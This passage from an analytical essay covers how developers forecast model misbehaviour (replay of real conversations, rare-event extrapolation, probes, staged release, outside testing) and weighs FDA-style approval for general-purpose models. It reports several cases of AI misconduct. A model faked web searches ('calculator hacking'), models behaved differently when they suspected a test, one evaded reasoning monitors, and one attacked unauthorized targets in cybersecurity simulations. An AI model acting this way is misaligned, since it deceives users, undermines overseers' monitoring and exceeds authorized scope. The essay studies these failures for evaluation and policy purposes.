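A developer can make its tests more realistic by building them from what people have already asked. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take real conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then labels the replies for known kinds of misconduct, such as deceiving the user about which tools it used, and an automated audit searches for new kinds. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, and they can check the forecast once people are using the model.

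The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the results from real use. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual tests, built from difficult past conversations, were right in seven, about what guessing would achieve.

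Predicting the size of the rates was harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but one was 21 times too low. That forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the replay software and the live product, which engineers can reduce.

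Replay also did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. That assumption works well when successive models are similar, and many of the rates had barely changed. Replay was closer for eight of the 11 kinds of misconduct whose rates changed substantially. Developers need forecasts most in these cases, because they cannot foresee a new problem by assuming that nothing will change. The audit would also have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only one fairly common fault, found in hindsight.

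Replay is closest to what medicine calls temporal validation, because the product stays the same and the messages are slightly older than the ones the new model will receive. It doesn't cover new uses. It also tests only one reply at a time, so it can't show how a user would respond to a more flattering model over several weeks. The main study excluded business accounts and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, so its results are weak evidence about a hospital's guideline assistant. The conversations also came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If some of them entered the new model's training data, the test would have the kind of data leak that medical researchers try to prevent.

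Agents edit files and use online services, so replaying their work requires simulating those services. In one experiment, a judge model was shown pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated record only 12% of the time. When the simulator also had access to the original files, past responses and read-only services, this rose to 49.5%, which means the judge could hardly tell the records apart. The simulation was less convincing in a later test of GPT-6 Astra, at 43%. A more capable model might notice differences that the judge missed.

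### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a one-in-ten chance of including it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to estimate such risks from far fewer queries. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text it might produce, so a tester can calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is without waiting for the model to give it. Most questions will have a tiny probability of producing that answer, but the probability varies between questions, and the pattern among the highest probabilities can suggest how high the largest would be in a much bigger set of questions.

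Suppose a developer tries 1,000 questions. The hundredth worst has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the harmful answer, the tenth worst one in a million, and the worst one in 10,000. These odds have nine, six and four zeros, so each tenfold step toward the extreme cuts the number of zeros by a third. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million questions will have about a one-in-15 chance of producing the answer, although the developer never saw a failure.

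The researchers tested this method on harmful outputs about 19 substances, using 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries each time. They could forecast how often much worse queries would appear in a larger set, even when the small set contained none. A common alternative formula for the extremes, the log-normal curve, moderately underestimated how bad the worst queries would be and so severely underestimated how often failures would occur.

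The method improves on the rule of three, which only counts failures, by using information from near misses. But the small set still has to come from the same source as the large one. If users discover a new trick that makes the model fail, the old questions won't include it. A tester also has to specify the harmful answer in advance, which is easier for a dangerous recipe than for a conversation that gradually encourages someone to stop taking medicine.

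### Releasing a model in stages

A company that can't predict how a model will behave can let a few people use it first. OpenAI did this briefly with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), a limited set of organizations got access first, and ChatGPT's paying users were to follow within days.

Limited early use can reveal faults that nobody had imagined before they affect more people. If 50,000 people each had 20 conversations with a new model, a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations would occur about ten times. Whether the company noticed would depend on what it measured, as the GPT-4o trial showed. A few days is also too short to reveal problems such as emotional dependence, and organizations that use a model for work will not use it the way a lonely person does at night. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI proposed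 an extra testing stage for volunteers who want to give direct feedback. They could report that a model "feels off" in ways that ratings don't capture, but people who volunteer to test software are not typical users.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Tests of behavior can't distinguish an honest model from one that is honest only when it suspects a test, so researchers also look inside the network. A simple method is a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognize a property from the network's internal numbers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) used probes on six models. In every model, a probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer.

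Probes can learn shortcuts, just as X-ray software can. Test prompts tend to look like exam questions, so a probe might detect a prompt's format rather than how the model has classified the prompt. A probe that works on one collection of tests therefore needs its own external validation on tests that look different.

Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, which could reveal a problem that no one had built a probe for. But the translation could be wrong, and researchers can check it only where they already know what the model is doing. A model's written reasoning is not a dependable substitute. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning revealed less about misconduct than its predecessor's, and that the model could sometimes evade monitors when told to. In response, OpenAI said it was investigating alternatives, such as monitors that read internal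 activity.

Like other diagnostic tests, such a monitor can produce mostly false alarms when the condition it looks for is rare. If one reply in 10,000 is dishonest, a monitor that catches 90% of dishonest replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would flag 90 dishonest replies and about 10,000 honest ones in a million. Those flags could still be useful for choosing which conversations to examine. An absence of flags would be reassuring only if the developer had measured the monitor's sensitivity on real cases of dishonesty, which are hard to collect.

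### What carries over from external validation

Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show why testing by outsiders remains valuable. Both examined whether a model stays within its assigned limits during a difficult cybersecurity exercise. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote a different scenario, in which all the actions were simulated. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Astra attacked unauthorized targets more often than Sol. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

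The two tests ranked the models in opposite orders, so OpenAI's result was a poor predictor even for a similar test. AISI adds that Astra often considered whether the scenario was a simulation, which may have made it more likely to attack. That would weaken the finding but not invalidate it, because other companies' models have taken unauthorized actions in a real environment after wrongly describing parts of it as simulated.

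Outside testers can also find faults in time to fix them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused a set of dangerous biology requests. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, and before the public release on November 17, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so users were probably never exposed to the fault.

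Independent data are harder to find than independent testers, because the developer owns the best sample of what people ask. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, instead of recent ChatGPT conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own data, and were right 64% of the time about which of two models would behave better. An outside group could therefore detect large differences between models, but not small ones. A newer public collection would probably help.

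Several external validation practices can be used almost unchanged to test how general-purpose models behave. Developers can test the exact version they will release, keep test cases out of training, set their measures and forecasts in advance, and have outsiders repeat the work with their own scenarios. For familiar uses and fairly common faults, replay can also give a rough estimate of how often a fault will occur, which most medical devices' public files do not include.

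The inference from tested settings to untested ones applies less well to general-purpose models. It assumes, as Justice and colleagues recognized, that the new setting is reasonably similar to the tested ones. A developer of a general-purpose model must also establish that the model behaves the same way when researchers aren't studying it, which was never a concern for prognostic scores, and the tools for doing so are still unreliable. Until they improve, good behavior in many tests is fair evidence of how a model will handle ordinary requests like those tested, but weak evidence of how it will act in rare situations where it has reason to act differently because it identifies the situation as real.

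## Proposals to require FDA-style approval of general-purpose models

Because tests provide so little evidence about rare, dangerous situations, supporters of approval regulation think a general-purpose model should stay off the market until its developer has better evidence. The FDA takes this approach to new drugs and class III devices, but no US statute requires it for general-purpose models.

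### The case for approval

Years before ChatGPT, *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposed that a federal agency review some complex algorithms before sale. It argued that criminal law and lawsuits would be "no match" for the problems such algorithms pose. The agency would need expert staff and political independence. It would sort algorithms into classes and require approval for only some classes.

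According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by 2023 industry leaders as well as regulators were calling for checks before release, and major laboratories accepted some testing in principle at a summit in Britain. Also in 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* compared foundation models with the highest-risk devices the FDA regulates and recommended similar oversight, with the developer responsible for proving safety. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposed requiring the largest projects to get approval before a big training run and again before release.

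The burden of proof matters most when test results are inconclusive. Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get weapon-making instructions out of a new model, and all of them fail. By the rule of three, as many as one attempt in 1,000 could still succeed. If a regulator required that limit to be one in 10,000, the laboratory would have to run about 27,000 more attempts before release, and all of those would have to fail too. Without an approval requirement, the laboratory can release the model immediately, and anyone who objects has to show that it is dangerous.

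Supporters also argue that requiring approval produces evidence that wouldn't otherwise exist. Drug companies run expensive controlled trials largely because they can't sell a new drug without them. RecovryAI likewise studied its assistant in patients because it wanted FDA authorization. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* adds that regulators should judge safety and efficacy together, and that AI policy has mostly neglected efficacy. An efficacy rule could have required developers to run experiments like the British one in which people who consulted a chatbot did no better than a control group.

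But a rule produces only the evidence it requires. Makers of 510(k) devices rarely have to show that their products improve patient outcomes, and few have published trials showing this. If an approval rule for general-purpose models accepted scores on public question sets, AI laboratories would supply many such scores.

### Objections and replies

Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) is the fullest academic treatment of the difficulties. They define approval regulation as a government license that depends on a required minimum of experiments. They doubt that a simple version would suit frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) because the product is hard to define, the range of possible harms is unknown, and responsibility is spread across many companies. But they don't rule out approval regulation, and think better tests and experience with lighter rules could make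 it more workable.

#### No fixed use and no agreed endpoint

A drug company asks for approval to treat a named disease, but a laboratory releasing a chatbot has no equivalent use to name. The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* therefore favors FDA-style review of finished applications. It warns that identifying every possible harm from a base model in advance may be impossible, and suggests financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, as a better guide for regulating these models. It would still require documentation of base models because reviewers of the applications need it.

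Under device law, regulators already approve medical products for specific uses. Applying the same approach to general-purpose models is the easiest version of the proposal to defend, because evaluators can specify the patients and count the errors. But it would leave general chatbots, which people consult on all kinds of subjects, without review.

Another reply is to approve models by capability. Only models above some threshold would need review, and reviewers would look for a short list of dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Reviewers wouldn't have to list every use, and testers could try hard to bring out each ability without needing a representative sample of users. However, a model that detects that it is being tested might perform below its ability, and harms that aren't on the list would go unexamined. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, would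 almost certainly have passed a review for weapons and cyberattacks.

Even for a listed danger, it isn't clear what a developer would have to measure. Evaluators can't run a trial that counts catastrophes the way a heart drug trial counts heart attacks, so they have to use substitutes, such as how much a model helps a novice with laboratory work. Medicine uses substitutes too. The Swedish breast-screening trial counted interval cancers instead of deaths, but doctors have long experience of how the two are related. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, and building one would require catastrophes to happen.

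The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a related criticism of OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal rules. It found that the most important requirements, including outside audits and evaluations of severe risks, depend on methods that don't exist yet.

The usual reply is to let the methods develop under supervision. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act partly because it would license outside organizations to judge developers' safety frameworks and wouldn't write technical standards into law. Leaving the standards out is sensible in a field where last year's test is often useless, but it also means Congress could pass the bill without anyone having decided what counts as a safe result.

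#### Frequent updates

AI laboratories replace models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. A 90-day review that began when GPT-6 Astra was ready would still have been under way when GPT-6.2 Astra was ready. A law article excerpted by the blog barnoldlaw (2020) lists speed, complexity and unpredictability as reasons an "FDA for algorithms" would be of limited use.

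In an early draft of a June 2026 executive order, the Trump administration asked developers for access to advanced models 90 days before release. The signed version shortened this waiting period to about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month is long enough to run a large set of existing tests but too short to learn how people's use of a model changes over a season.

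A regulator could let minor updates through without a new review, as the FDA does with predetermined change control plans, but deciding which updates are minor is difficult. OpenAI's standard tests didn't catch the sycophancy in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so a company applying such a rule in good faith might well have classed that update as minor.

#### Delay, small developers and open models

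One critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* objects that approval would slow deployment, raise barriers to entry and concentrate power in regulators. The concern about entry is reasonable, since a fixed cost that Google would hardly notice could put a small company out of business. Regulators can reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Even with an exemption, delays would still harm people who would have benefited from having a model sooner.

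Approval is harder to apply to models with public weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained network, and a developer can't take them back after publishing them. Supporters of approval see this as a good reason to check the model before release. Developers of open models can answer that requiring approval might amount to a ban, because nobody can vouch for every version that strangers will make. The FRONTIER Act takes an intermediate approach by listing the release of weights among the changes to a model that can call for a new risk assessment.

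#### Capture and abuse

A regulator can come to serve the companies it oversees, which economists call capture. Large laboratories would have the most to gain, because they could help shape tests that their competitors can't afford. Mandatory industry fees can give an agency enough money to hire experts, but they also make it dependent on the industry, a problem the FDA has had for decades.

Officials can also misuse the power to refuse approval. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called an earlier bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *RTFB*), comparing it to censorship before publication. Courts have not settled how far that comparison applies to AI models.

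Even without an approval law, the government has intervened in these decisions. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain US approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as an unprecedented use of export controls. In September a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the White House to release its framework for reviewing frontier models. A statute could at least set out the grounds for refusal and a way to appeal. Anyone worried about political abuse therefore has to compare an approval law with the current improvised controls, as well as with no controls at all.

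### What current rules require as evidence

A law on general-purpose models could copy three features of external validation. The tester is independent, the developer hasn't seen the test data, and the data resemble real use. The main rules contain little of this.

| Rule | Testing by an independent party | Data the developer hasn't seen | Data representative of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators | Not required | Not required |
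| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to California | Not required | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | None reported | None reported |
| EU AI Act | Not in the Act itself; expected under its voluntary code, with exceptions | Not required, though the code addresses leaks of test data into training | The code asks for external validity |
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator checks whether controls work | None reported | None reported |

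California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report serious incidents. A developer in California could comply by writing and running all its own tests and stating that no outsider took part. That disclosure would be useful to readers, but the law wouldn't require the company to add outside testing.

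*A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, identifies independent audits as the main difference between the Illinois law and the other two. How much they add depends on what the auditor examines. Even an honest audit of a company's procedures may contain no new evidence about the model. If the pneumonia company had promised to test its software on held-out patients from its own hospital, an auditor could confirm that it kept the promise, but the software would still never have been tested on X-rays from anywhere else.

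The EU AI Act goes further than the state laws because it requires testing. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes the models trained with the most computing power, must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself and restrict it if necessary. A voluntary code of practice, which gives developers one way to meet their duties, calls for evaluations with external validity, meaning that the results indicate reasonably well how the model behaves outside the test. This provision is closer to the medical principle than anything else in these rules. But the code doesn't specify a sample of users or a pass mark, so developers have wide discretion over how to show external validity.

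#### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters AI companies should police themselves.

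*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies later agreed to each hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027. The hiring deadline is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors would presumably check. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

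In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment or what independence means. A firm that helped design a company's controls could later assess them, and a narrow assessment could pass for a broad endorsement. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the gap is real. Two of the six companies could hire auditors of very different rigor and both meet their commitments.

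### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

Two federal proposals show how much the details of outside review can matter. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending in committee. Anthropic has circulated a rival draft on Capitol Hill, and Politico published it on October 16.

The *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would require two kinds of review. Every large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety framework. The very largest would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework was good enough and report at least every six months. The standard is close to the FDA's standard for drugs, because a model's expected benefits would have to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means a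 risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

The bill still isn't approval regulation, because a developer must publish a report on a new model by the time of release but doesn't have to wait for a favorable assessment. The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model's development or use by emergency order, but only after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

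The bill's sections on audits and assessments allow hidden test cases and samples that resemble real use, but don't require either. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for assessments, and could order an extra one to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". A verifier could lose its license if models it had passed turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a reason to examine models carefully, which matters because the bill also protects them from nearly all lawsuits.

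Anthropic's draft uses the same thresholds for deaths and damage but would make a model harder to block. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. Evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours.

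Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that those evaluators could certify themselves, and that the department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. That seems likely, because both proposals let a developer choose and pay its auditor, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, a lax verifier could lose its license.

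Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects to the instructions that Anthropic's draft gives the court. A judge would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm of leaving it available. The draft would also override state laws on frontier models, including those of California, New York and Illinois. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, argues that a federal law that replaces state rules should at least be able to evolve. This may be the most important criticism for external validation. If researchers developed a good way to test models on unseen, realistic data, the Commerce Department could require it under the FRONTIER Act, while under Anthropic's draft Congress would have to pass another law.

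An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft included "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Hashim considers the draft's provisions better than the FRONTIER Act's on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic fears government action against itself more than it fears a government unable to act against everyone. That fear isn't unreasonable after the Commerce Department's order in June. It explains why a company might want a judge involved, but it is a poor reason to let evaluators certify themselves.

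### Where the sides part

Much of the disagreement is about what should happen when nobody can show whether a model is safe. Under an approval rule, the model could not be released. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would stay available unless the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophe, and under Anthropic's draft, it would stay available unless a judge agreed to block it. These differences would be small if tests could show whether a model is safe, but with current tests, the default will often determine whether it is available.

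People who expect irreversible harm, such as a pandemic, tend to want models approved before release, since monitoring afterward can't undo it. Those who expect mostly ordinary, correctable mistakes think delay does more harm. Both could be right about different failures of the same model, which is a reason to require approval only for a few dangerous capabilities and use monitoring for faults like sycophancy.

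They also disagree about whether a requirement would improve the tests or just make weak ones official. Regulators could find out by having two licensed evaluators examine the same model without sharing their methods, then checking whether they reach the same verdict. The early signs aren't good, since OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute ranked the same two models in opposite orders on similar tests. If independent evaluators continued to disagree that much, an approval decision would depend heavily on which one the developer hired.

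Someone who thinks officials will use approval to punish companies they dislike has grounds to oppose it even if the tests are excellent, but could still support a rule that only requires evidence. Under such a rule, an outside evaluator could write test cases, keep them from the developer, run them on the exact version due for release and publish the results, while the company would still decide whether to release the model. The FDA can both demand such evidence and refuse permission. Legislators could require the evidence without requiring permission, though a company could then release a model despite bad results.
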